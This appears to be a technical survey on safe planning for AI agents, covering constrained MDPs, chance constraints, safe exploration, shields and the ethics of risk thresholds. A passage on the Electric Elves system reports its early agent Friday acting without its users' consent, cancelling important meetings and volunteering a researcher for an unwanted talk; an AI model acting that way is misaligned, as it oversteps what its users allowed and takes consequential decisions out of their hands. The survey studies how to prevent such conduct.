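The repeated check has to be fast because the agent may be waiting to act. To test how several agents behave together, the checker combines their plans into one automaton with a state for every combination of individual states. The two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so there are 12 combinations, but twenty agents with three states each would have about 3.5 billion.

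Gordon reduced the work of rechecking a changed plan in two ways. She proved that certain changes to edges and their conditions always preserve certain classes of properties, so an agent that makes only these changes does not need to check again. She found counterexamples for other changes, and for those she wrote incremental algorithms that recheck only the part of the plan the change may have affected. In her experiments, one of these algorithms was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

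Some changes to a plan can be known to be safe in advance, because a plan stands for all the action sequences it allows and a "never" property must hold in every one. If learning only removes sequences, the property still holds in those that remain. If learning adds a sequence, such as letting the carrying rover deliver in a situation where it used to wait, the new sequence may break the property. Even narrowing the condition on one edge may add sequences, because Gordon's plans use "else" to label an edge that covers all remaining actions, and the narrowing may move actions to that edge.

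Gordon's method handles other agents better than the 1994 framework does, as long as their plans are known. It also works without predicting which permitted action an agent will choose, because the checker covers all of them. But in her automata, the agents' combined actions fully determine the next state. A checker could prove that the disk agent never runs the deletion before the backup, and the agent would still lose 5% of its files to silent failures, because the proof covers only the order of the commands and not their effects.

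Researchers are still working on how to combine learning with verification. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) criticises the common practice of verifying a policy only after training it, because the proof may no longer apply once the environment or the goal changes. He proposes that an agent learn a world model that a verifier can analyse, and that the verifier test each update while learning continues.

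Delgrange wants to extend one existing technique, safe policy improvement, in which the agent keeps a set of models that all fit its data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one under every model. He notes that these methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments. He illustrates the remaining danger with a warehouse robot that discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The robot's learned model predicts that the route is safe only because the robot has never seen the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The paper sets out a research agenda, and a full system of this kind does not yet exist.

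### Safety rules inside a Markov decision process

Pynadath and Tambe (2001) presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* as a response to Weld and Etzioni's "call to arms". They added safety constraints to a Markov decision process (MDP), which allows actions to have uncertain outcomes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) extended this work in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* and gave the full algorithm and proofs.

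The work grew out of Electric Elves, a system that supported a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give presentations. At first, Friday learned from examples when to act alone and when to ask. If the user did not answer within five minutes, it acted anyway. This version cancelled the group's weekly research meeting and a meeting with the division director. It also volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give, and postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

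The researchers replaced the learned rules with an MDP that weighed the cost of mistakes, delays and interruptions. Users also knew things about themselves that the model did not, and few could have expressed them as rewards and probabilities. Constraints gave them a simpler way to do so. There are four types:

| Constraint | What the policy must guarantee |
|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability of ever reaching the state is 0 |
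| Forbidden action | The probability of ever taking the action in a given state is 0 |
| Required state | The probability of eventually reaching the state is 1 |
| Required action | The probability of eventually taking the action in a given state is 1 |

Some users forbade any state in which Friday had moved a meeting to lunchtime. A user who always answers questions when in the office could forbid Friday from doing anything except ask while the user is there.

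### How the algorithm enforces the rules

The usual way to solve an MDP is value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the reward obtainable from each state until the estimates settle. Scerri and colleagues replaced that single number with three values, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F records whether the agent might violate a forbidding constraint, N is the set of requirements that it is certain to meet, and U is the expected reward. For each action a in state s, the algorithm computes them as follows:

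- F is true if s is a forbidden state, if a is a forbidden action in s, or if F is true for any possible next state.
- N contains the requirements that s or a meets directly, together with those that appear in N for every possible next state.
- U is the immediate reward plus the average U of the next states, weighted by their probabilities.

The algorithm then prefers actions for which F is false. It breaks ties by choosing actions that meet more requirements, and any remaining ties by choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

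Suppose, for example, that the disk agent's backup still fails 5% of the time, but the agent can see whether it worked. The user forbids the state in which the file is on neither the disk nor tape.

| Where the file is | Action | Possible results | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk only | Delete | Lost | True |
| Disk only | Back up | Disk only (5%), disk and tape (95%) | False |
| Disk and tape | Delete | Tape only | False |

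The agent backs up the file until it sees a copy on tape and then deletes it, so the probability of losing the file is 0. No reward for quick results can change this, because the algorithm compares rewards only after it has compared F.

A constraint can also rule out earlier actions that would make the harm unavoidable. Suppose a cleaning program, once started, deletes everything on the disk and nobody can stop it. Starting it does no immediate harm, but if the file has no tape copy, every continuation leads to the forbidden state, so the algorithm rules out starting the program. The user therefore does not have to foresee each step that leads to the harm.

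Scerri and colleagues proved that a policy from this algorithm has zero probability of violating a forbidding constraint if and only if F is false in the starting state. The proof groups states by the fewest steps in which the agent could reach a violation, and shows that F becomes true for each group in turn. F depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. An error in the 5% would therefore not affect the guarantee, but leaving the possibility of failure out of the model would.

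They gave a shorter proof for requirements, which hold with certainty exactly when N contains all of them. This result has an exception. Suppose the user requires a copy on tape. An agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, since the chance of k failures in a row is 0.05ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. But a failed backup returns the agent to its starting state, where the requirement is still unmet, so the algorithm never adds the requirement to N. Scerri and colleagues chose to count such loops as failures because no fixed number of steps guarantees success.

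Users can also give the agent conflicting constraints. Dont-disturb avoided contradictions by protecting only what was true at the start, but one user may require a state that another has forbidden. By default, the algorithm then obeys the prohibition and breaks the requirement, though a designer can reverse this priority. The agent can also use the computed values to detect the conflict and tell the user. The default order resembles Weld and Etzioni's ranking, which puts safety before the goal.

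### Where zero probability is too strict

The guarantee depends on the agent seeing the state. If the backup fails silently, the agent knows only that it has run the command. Deleting the file then leads to a loss in 5% of cases, so F is true and the algorithm rules out the deletion. Ten more backups would not change this, because some tiny chance of failure would remain. The agent therefore never frees any space.

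An MDP can include changes that other people make, but these can also undermine the rule. Suppose a colleague might erase both the file and its tape copy at any time. F is then true in every state where the file still exists, even if the agent does nothing. Because all actions tie on F, the algorithm falls back on requirements and reward. It treats a 1% chance of losing the file the same as a 99% chance, and it may delete the file without a backup if that earns the reward sooner. A small unavoidable risk thus removes the protection against large avoidable risks. Notifying the user helps only if the user then relaxes or rewrites the constraint. To compare risks, the algorithm would have to track the probability of a violation, which F does not record.

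### Results from Electric Elves

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes without asking. Scerri and colleagues reported that Friday never repeated its early disasters after the switch to MDPs. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too soon.

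Researchers who had built the system and used it themselves compared it before and after the change. Their comparison also mostly reflects the new reward model, since a Friday that penalizes wrong cancellations asks before cancelling, whether or not a user has added a constraint.

In a separate experiment, the researchers combined all users' constraints into a set of 10 and applied them to the MDP for delaying meetings. The constraints removed 1,180 of the MDP's 2,760 states and reduced the average number of actions available in each remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. They also halved the logarithm of the number of possible strategies, comparable to going from a trillion options to a million.

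The constraints also made planning faster. The time to compute a policy fell by 28% for the original MDP and by 53% for an enlarged version with 4,400 states. Weld and Etzioni had been unsure whether ruling out actions would speed up their planner or force it to search deeper. In an MDP of fixed size, the algorithm must evaluate every permitted state and action, so each one the constraints rule out reduces the computation.

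The constraints still left many strategies open, and no single user could or would supply all 10. The constraints also did not cover everything users came to dislike. Friday tracked its users and posted their locations on a web page, which made them feel they had less privacy. Some users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

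### Uncertainty about whether a rule applies

Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006), in *Asimovian Multiagents*, applied Asimov's first two laws to teams of people and agents. The Second Law says that a robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. An agent therefore has to judge whether obeying an order would cause harm, and it may lack the information to do so.

They identified three difficulties in putting Asimov's laws into practice. First, Asimov wrote for one robot and one person, whereas real systems often involve teams. Second, the laws use abstract words such as "harm", which designers have to replace with concrete conditions. Third, both agents and people may have imperfect information. Their main proposal addresses the third difficulty by requiring an agent to detect that it is uncertain and overcome the uncertainty while still obeying the laws. They illustrated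 the approach in two domains and used different concrete rules in each, which suggests that a single definition of harm would not have worked for both.

If the disk agent is told to delete a file and does not know whether a readable copy exists, it should therefore check first, which it could do by testing the tape or asking the user. The 1994 planner has no step for checking.

Asking a person has risks of its own, which Scerri and colleagues had calculated for Friday. Suppose that Friday asks its user whether to delay a meeting, and takes the decision itself if it has no answer by time T. The expected value of this strategy is

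∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + (1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt) [Q_agent(T) − W(T)].

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, the two Q terms are the expected quality of the user's decision and of the agent's, and W(t) is the penalty for keeping everyone else waiting until time t. The first part covers cases where the user answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

For a small meeting in which the user takes an active part, the model gave these values, where higher is better:

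| User's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60,000,000 | 31.4 |

Asking helps because the user usually has better information than Friday. Waiting indefinitely for an answer is by far the worst choice, because the user may never reply and the harm to the others keeps growing. A time limit solves this only if the agent can make a reasonable decision when the time runs out. In the early version of Friday, the five-minute limit forced it to decide with too little information, so it cancelled the weekly research meeting.

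The MDP version could also postpone the meeting by a single larger step, which carried a penalty but gave the user more time to answer and Friday more time to gather information. The disk agent could likewise move a doubtful file to a temporary folder on another disk until its owner replies.

The calculation treats each decision separately. Scerri and colleagues pointed out that an agent that hands one person many decisions at once is less likely to get a prompt answer to any of them, and they left this problem to future work.

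## How much risk of harm may a plan carry?

The algorithm that Scerri and colleagues built for Friday allows no risk of reaching a forbidden state. An agent that sees the results of its actions can sometimes meet this standard with little extra work. If the disk agent can see when a backup fails and retries until it succeeds, then at a 5% failure rate it needs an average of 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 attempts per file, or about 21 attempts for 20 files.

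### Plans that always reach the goal

Planning researchers call a policy strong if it reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps, whatever the outcomes of its actions. They call it strong cyclic if it may loop but can still reach the goal from every state it enters.

"Back up until a copy appears, then delete" is a strong cyclic policy but not a strong one, because the backup could fail any number of times in a row. If earlier failures do not affect later attempts, the policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and only about one file in 8,000 needs more than three attempts. Scerri and colleagues' test for required states accepts only strong policies, so their algorithm counts the retry loop as a failure.

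If the tape drive is broken, every attempt fails, and the agent repeats the loop without ever freeing any space. The policy is still safe because no files are lost, but it no longer achieves its goal. A policy can also be certain to reach its goal and do damage on the way, so the designer still has to forbid the states in which a file is lost.

### Why a ban on all risk forbids too much

Retrying works because a failed backup changes nothing. Suppose that one backup in a million corrupts the original. An agent that is allowed no risk of harm then can't back up the file, and it can't delete the file without a backup, so it never frees any space.

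Moral rules that admit no exceptions have the same problem. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Michael Huemer (2010) points out that nearly every factual claim has a nonzero probability given a person's evidence. If breaking a promise is always wrong, and any risk of breaking one counts, then every act is wrong, because any act might break a promise the person has forgotten. If the rule applies only when the violation is certain, it almost never applies. The remaining option is to set a probability threshold above which the rule forbids the act, whatever its benefits.

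In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) simulated a rover on real Martian terrain. They found that the rover could not explore safely if they required a probability of 1 that it could get back.

A designer can accept some risk and limit it, rather than hide it by leaving the one-in-a-million outcome out of the model. Boutilier and colleagues list several ways to judge a planner, including whether it reaches a goal with sufficient probability while avoiding disastrous states with near certainty. The designer has to decide which probabilities count as "sufficient" and "near certainty".

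### A limit on expected harm

One way to limit a plan's risk of harm is to use a constrained Markov decision process (MDP). It adds a cost C(s, a) to an ordinary MDP, such as the expected number of files lost when the agent takes action a in state s. The aim is to find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d.

Moldovan and Abbeel credit Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* with showing how to solve such problems efficiently. One method is linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. The variables here are state-action frequencies. Each x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less according to the discount factor γ. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, the program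 is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) x(s, a) for every state s′,
- Σ x(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ d,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The equation for s′ requires the visits to that state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Without it, the program could count reward from states that the agent cannot reach. Once the program finds the best frequencies, the agent chooses a in s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of the frequencies of all actions in s.

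Suppose an agent makes a single choice, and the limit on expected harm is 0.02 per run. One option gives a reward of 10 and causes harm 5% of the time. The other gives a reward of 6 and is harmless. If the agent takes the risky option with probability x, its expected reward is 10x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + 4x and its expected harm is 0.05x. The limit requires x ≤ 0.4, so the best policy takes the risky option 40% of the time and has an expected reward of 7.6.

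An agent that had to make the same choice in every run would take the safe option and earn 6, so the extra 1.6 comes from randomising. In larger problems, a linear program with one equation per state and one cost limit has an optimal solution in which the agent randomises in at most one state.

Whether that randomness is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. A city that counts accidents over 1,000 runs can expect 20, which is the number it allowed. But a pedestrian who meets the agent after it has picked the risky option faces a known 5% risk. Taking the risky option on a fixed schedule, in two of every five runs, gives the same averages and leaves that pedestrian no safer. If the designer wants nobody to face a risk above 2%, the limit has to apply to each action, and the agent will then always choose the safe option.

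Randomising also makes the agent harder to inspect, because an observer who sees a single risky action can't tell whether the agent is working as intended or has a fault. Moldovan and Abbeel found that their random policies sometimes wandered and explored inefficiently, so whenever a policy assigned probability to several actions, they had the agent take the safest of them. In the example, the agent would always take the safe option and give up the extra 1.6.

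### One harm in every run, or a hundred in a few

Expected cost does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. An agent that breaks one vase in every run and an agent that breaks 100 vases in 1% of runs both break one vase per run on average. A chance constraint limits the probability that any harm happens, however large the harm is. With a limit of 2%, it rejects the first agent and accepts the second, and it would still accept the second if that agent broke a million vases in 1% of runs.

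A designer who cares about both how often harm happens and how bad it gets can limit both. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework allows any number of constraints at once, including a limit on the probability of leaving a set of safe states and actions.

A planner can handle a chance constraint with the methods used for expected cost. The designer adds a fluent that records whether harm has already happened, and assigns a cost of 1 to the first harm and 0 to any later harm. The total cost of a run is then 1 if there was any harm and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of harm.

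If a limit on total harm discounts future harm, an agent may meet it by postponing the damage. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a harm of size 1 at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the total. The designer therefore has to leave harm undiscounted or choose a γ that represents something real, such as a 1% chance at every step that the run ends.

Another approach sets no limit on risk but makes the agent averse to it. *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pimentel and Brem, 2013), which reports work from the 1990s, scales the value V of a final state to between 0 and 1 and has the planner maximise the expected value of V^(1−R). A larger robustness factor R reduces the benefit of replacing a good outcome with an excellent one and gives more weight to avoiding bad outcomes.

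A test of this used a robot arm that stacks blocks, succeeds 72% of the time, and scores more for lifting valuable blocks higher. In 10,000 simulated runs, raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the average score from 32.06 to 31.50 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 9.67 to 6.82. The more cautious plan could score at most 43, while the best possible score was 51.

This reduces risk while giving up little, though Pimentel and Brem measured it for only one starting arrangement and two settings of R. The designer also cannot tell from R how likely a bad outcome is, so keeping that probability below 2% would require trying different values of R and simulating the plan each one produces.

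### States with no way back

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, or can no longer stay safe. Either can happen without the other. A rover stuck in a crater may be unable to reach its goal but have harmed nobody, while an agent that has erased the only copy of a paper may still finish its task.

Dead ends can also prevent a planner from comparing policies by expected cost. In a stochastic shortest path problem, a kind of MDP in which every step has a cost and the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, planners usually assume that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. An agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so any policy that might enter one has an infinite expected cost. If the agent cannot rule out dead ends, expected cost then doesn't distinguish a policy with a 1% chance of entering one from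 a policy with a 99% chance. A designer can make these policies comparable by assigning dead ends a large but finite cost, or by having the planner first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then minimise cost.

Agents that learn by exploring face a harder version of this problem because they may not know where the dead ends are. Most exploration methods assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy, so every mistake is reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel observed that physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption. A model helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and a skier can ski into a valley with no lift.

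### Exploring only where the agent can return

Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the assumption with a constraint. The agent starts in a home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy until somebody recalls it at a random time T. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ. That probability averages over the outcomes of actions, the recall time, and the agent's belief about how its environment works. The agent observes its current state but does not yet fully know the environment's dynamics.

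They showed by counterexample that three simpler definitions fail.

- A designer could forbid certain states and moves. But in one of their examples, a safe policy and a policy that is certain to end in a trap begin with the same move. The danger depends on what the agent does afterwards.
- The agent could check that every map it considers possible contains some way home. This is not enough if the way home is on the left in one map and on the right in the other, and the agent cannot tell which map is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes a medical case of the same form. One of two drugs will cure a patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell them apart.
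- The agent could plan with the average of all the maps. Suppose that a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average map, it opens on half of all attempts, so the agent expects to get through by trying repeatedly.

The broken tape drive is an example of this last mistake. If 5% of drives are broken and the rest always work, an agent that knows only the 5% average failure rate will expect retrying to succeed.

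Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their algorithm plans with the average map but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each move. For a move that either always works or never does, and works with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. In the average map, the agent needs an expected 1/p attempts, so the penalties add up to 2(1 − p). If p is 0.8, the algorithm treats a 20% risk of being stranded as a 40% risk. The agent may refuse some safe moves, but the actual risk stays within the limit.

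The algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP to compute the best return policy from every state. It then uses a constrained MDP to look for the policy that explores most while keeping the probability of return high enough.

The Mars test used height data for an area of 2 km by 1 km, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The test used entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, to measure how much of its uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps.

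| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the plain average map learned just as little, even with a required probability of staying safe of 0.98. Among the safe rovers, those allowed more risk learned more, and the rover with a required probability of 0.70 learned almost five times as much as the one with 0.98. These figures come from a single stretch of terrain. In randomly generated grid worlds, the safety constraint also increased the share of squares the agent explored.

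*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a set of states known to be safe and tries only moves it can already show to be safe. The algorithm assumes that each of the agent's moves has only one possible outcome.

Requiring that the rover be able to return protects the rover better than it protects its surroundings. In the Mars model, a state records only the rover's position, so a rover that crushed an instrument could still count as having returned home. If the state also recorded the instrument's condition, the rover would have to be able to repair it to get back to s₀. The constraint would then resemble Weld and Etzioni's restore, extended to every recorded fluent, and changes that the task requires would count as obstacles to returning.

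### Shields

A shield is a separate component that removes unsafe actions before the agent can take them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built shields for agents that learn by trial and error, so that an agent stays safe even while it knows little about its task.

Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to save energy and learn how energy use depends on the water level.

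The designer supplies two things: the safety rules, in a formal language for statements about time, and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm combines them into a game between the agent and the environment. At each turn, the environment chooses what the agent observes, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent wins if it never breaks a safety rule. The shield follows from the game in three steps:

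1. Start with all the game states in which the agent has broken no rule.
2. Remove every state in which some observation would leave the agent with no action that leads to another state in the set. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
3. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions that lead to another remaining state.

For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 93, three seconds of maximum inflow would bring the level to 99, but at 94 the tank could reach its capacity of 100 before the agent could close the valve. The shield therefore acts before a problem is visible. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car approaching a cliff that must brake long before the edge.

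A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. The checking version also works with an agent that has finished learning and does not know about the shield. It must stay in place permanently, because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the rules whenever the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also proved that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, a violation would then be possible whatever the agent did next.

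In their experiments, every reported time for computing a shield was two seconds or less. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing how well the agent learned to play. For the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but they found it sooner with one.

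One grid-world comparison is relevant to the choice between constraints and penalties. The shielded robot and the ordinary unshielded robot both reached the highest score, but an unshielded robot that received a large penalty for unsafe moves never did.

These are small, simulated problems, and the designers knew the relevant dynamics. Shields also enforce zero risk and ignore how likely each outcome is. If the environment could cause a violation whatever the agent did, the algorithm would remove the starting state and there would be no shield. If the risk limit is above zero, a fixed list of safe actions is not enough, because whether an action is acceptable depends on the risks the agent takes later, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's first counterexample.

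The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The game counts any other behaviour as a win for the agent, so the guarantee no longer applies if a pipe bursts and 5 litres flow in every second. Alshiekh and colleagues regard the need for a model as the main drawback of their method, but argue that no method can avoid it if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

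### Leaving out unlikely outcomes

A shield's abstraction may be crude, but it has to include everything that could happen. Planners for large MDPs, by contrast, often save time by using a reduced model that keeps only some outcomes of each action, such as the most likely one. If an omitted outcome occurs, the agent has no action ready and has to stop and plan again.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, point out that some states are unsafe to replan in. For example, a robot on a sidewalk has a 10% chance of sliding into the street if it moves at high speed and a 2% chance if it moves at low speed. A model that leaves out sliding makes both speeds look equally safe, and if the robot does slide, it has to replan in traffic.

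Their remedy is to use the full model only near danger. A person specifies which kinds of state are unsafe for replanning, and the planner uses 30 sample problems to estimate how likely the agent is to reach such a state. The planner considers every outcome where that probability is at least 25%, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere.

They tested this mixed model in 100 simulated trials per problem and counted how often the agent entered a risky state without an action ready. The problems involved charging an electric car, driving on a racetrack and sailing in changing winds. The table shows the lowest and highest averages for each kind of problem.

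| Problems | Most likely outcome only | Two outcomes per action | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car | 11.9–19.9 | 6.6–12.1 | 0 |
| Racetrack | 20.8–28.0 | 0–16.3 | 0–17.0 |
| Sailing | 9.6–52.9 | 11.6–33.2 | 0–13.3 |

The mixed model did best on most problems, but on one racetrack it left the agent unprepared 17.0 times, compared with 11.6 times for the model with two outcomes per action. Its cost was 0.3% to 17% higher than the optimal policy's. It took 21% to 46% less time than the full model on the car problems and at least 72% less on the others.

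The electric car results are encouraging, but the method gives no guarantee. The 25% cut-off applies to the chance of reaching danger, not the severity of the harm. The sidewalk robot has a 27% chance of sliding into the street if it takes three steps at high speed, so the planner would use the full model. With two steps the chance is 19%, and the planner could leave sliding out of its model.

### Do permitted risks add up?

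A limit on risk must also specify what it applies to. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* as an objection to moral rules with a threshold, and Tarsney describes their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can stop them only by shooting them. The sniper may shoot a deliberate killer but never an innocent person, and does not know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. For each skier, the probability of innocence is just below the threshold, so the sniper may shoot either one. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so the sniper may not shoot both.

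The same thing happens when an agent deletes files. Suppose that each deletion has a 0.6% chance of damaging some other file, and that no action may carry a risk above 1%. The agent may delete two files one after the other, although the combined risk is 1 − 0.994² ≈ 1.2%. It may even delete 100 files this way, which brings the risk to 45%. But it may not delete two files with a single command, because that one action would carry a 1.2% risk. Whether the agent may delete both files therefore depends on how the designer has divided the work into commands.

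The obvious fix is to apply the limit to the whole policy, as a chance constraint does. The agent could then delete one of the two files or look for a safer way to delete both. This works for a single run if the agent sticks to its policy. But if it deletes the first file, sees that nothing went wrong and plans again with a fresh limit of 1%, it will delete the second file too. To stay within the original limit, it has to remember that it has already taken a 0.6% risk and has only about 0.4% left.

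After every step, Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, as they wrote it, makes the agent's current position the new home state and plans again. This is a weakness because the required probability of return then applies to each new plan and not to the whole journey.

Huemer argues that a limit on whole policies fails for a different reason. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and courts convict a defendant only if the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.001%. This seems very cautious. But if every conviction carried a 0.001% risk, the combined risk of punishing somebody innocent would reach about 1% after 1,000 convictions, and after a million, somebody innocent would almost certainly have been punished. Applied to the whole policy of convicting people, the threshold would therefore forbid almost any justice system in a large society.

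He also asks whose actions should count. If everyone's do, one jury may have to acquit because of risks other juries took. If only a jury's own actions count, the standard of proof depends on who happens to serve. Designers of planning agents face the same choice. If the risks are independent, a hundred agents that each take the full 1% risk of harm they are allowed have a 63% chance of causing at least one harm. One agent that takes a new 1% risk every day has a 97% chance of causing harm within a year.

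A limit on a whole policy is therefore precise only once the designer specifies how long it lasts and which agents share it. Huemer's example of the courts shows that no such choice will suit a rule meant to be absolute. A designer who only wants to cap the number of accidents on one building site has an easier task, because the site and the job have an end.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith that moral constraints protect individuals, not groups added together. On this view, the sniper may shoot both skiers, because neither faces a risk above the threshold. Huemer answers with a case in which a soldier can end a war in several ways. One is to shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. Another is to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If nobody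 may face a risk above 10%, the soldier has to choose the city, since each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10%. Likewise, a limit of 1% per user would let an agent wipe the files of one user in every hundred, if it chose the user at random.

Tarsney defends thresholds by judging each choice separately. He holds that the sniper makes two choices even when one bullet would kill both skiers, so the number of bullets makes no difference. But he admits the awkward result that the sniper may kill both with one bullet only if it was also possible to shoot them one at a time. If the sniper could only hit both or neither, there would be a single choice with too much risk, and shooting would be wrong.

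He also gives a reason for choosing a particular threshold. On assumptions that any believer in absolute duties should accept, in the simplest cases an option that is certainly permissible beats a risky one once the risk of wrongdoing reaches 50%. He concedes that this threshold would be far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person. It would be just as lax for an agent that deletes files, so a designer cannot use the argument to choose between 1% and 2%.

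Huemer proposes giving up absolute priority and assigning harm a finite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. Two risks of 0.6% then weigh twice as much as one, and if each deletion is worth its risk, making both is worth the combined risk.

A penalty for each harm also behaves differently from a limit in the example with payoffs of 10 and 6. The risky option has a payoff 4 higher and causes 0.05 harms on average, so the two options are equally good if the penalty is 80 per harm. With any lower penalty, the agent always takes the risk, and with any higher penalty it never does. The penalty does not cap the number of harms, and at 80 per harm, an agent would knowingly cause one for any task with a payoff above 80.

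## How can an agent plan safely when it cannot see the whole state?

An agent can respect a limit on risk only if it can estimate the risk it is about to take. Suppose the disk agent's backup still fails silently 5% of the time, but the agent can now check the copy by trying to read it from the tape. The check returns "ok" for 90% of good backups and 20% of failed ones.

Before any check, the agent's belief that the backup failed is 5%. After one "ok", Bayes' rule gives

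P(failed | ok) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 1.16%.

The numerator is the probability that the backup failed and passed the check anyway. The denominator is the probability of an "ok" from either kind of backup. After a second, independent "ok", the belief is

P(failed | ok, ok) = (0.05 × 0.2²) / (0.05 × 0.2² + 0.95 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.26%.

If the agent may delete a file only when it believes the risk of losing it is at most 1%, it needs two "ok" results.

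A rejection raises the belief that the backup failed to 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 29.6%. The backup is still probably good, because the check also rejects 10% of good backups, and there are 19 times as many good backups as failed ones. The agent can make a new backup or keep checking the old one, but if it keeps checking, it needs three "ok" results to make up for the rejection.

All of this assumes that the errors in different checks are independent. If every later check repeats the result of the first, the belief stays at 1.16% however often the agent checks.

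### Checking has costs and risks of its own

The check changes no files, but it can show whether a later deletion is acceptable. Gathering information is therefore a safety measure, and the planner has to decide when it is worth the time.

A check reduces risk only if its result can change what the agent does. If the agent deletes the file whatever the result, it loses the file in 5% of runs, the same as if it had not checked. If it deletes the file only after "ok", it loses the file in 1% of runs, but it frees no space in 13.5% of runs, and in most of those the backup was good.

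Checking the state can also cause harm. If each reading of the tape has a 0.1% chance of ruining the copy just after the check, no number of checks can bring the risk below 0.1%, because the last one may have ruined it. Gathering information about people can reduce their privacy, as it did for Friday's users.

### Limiting the risk of a whole policy

A chance-constrained POMDP adds a set of forbidden states, a number of steps N, and a risk limit Δ to an ordinary POMDP. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose execution risk, the probability of entering a forbidden state within N steps, is at most Δ.

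Adding up the risk at each step would overstate it. A file that is lost at step 1 is still lost at step 10, so a 1% chance of losing it at the start would count as 10% after ten steps. The calculation has to count only the first violation. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) gives the formula for an agent that sees its state. If r(s) is the probability of a violation in state s, the execution risk from s is

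ER(s) = r(s) + (1 − r(s)) Σ T(s, π(s), s′) ER(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The factor 1 − r(s) restricts the second part to runs without a violation in s.

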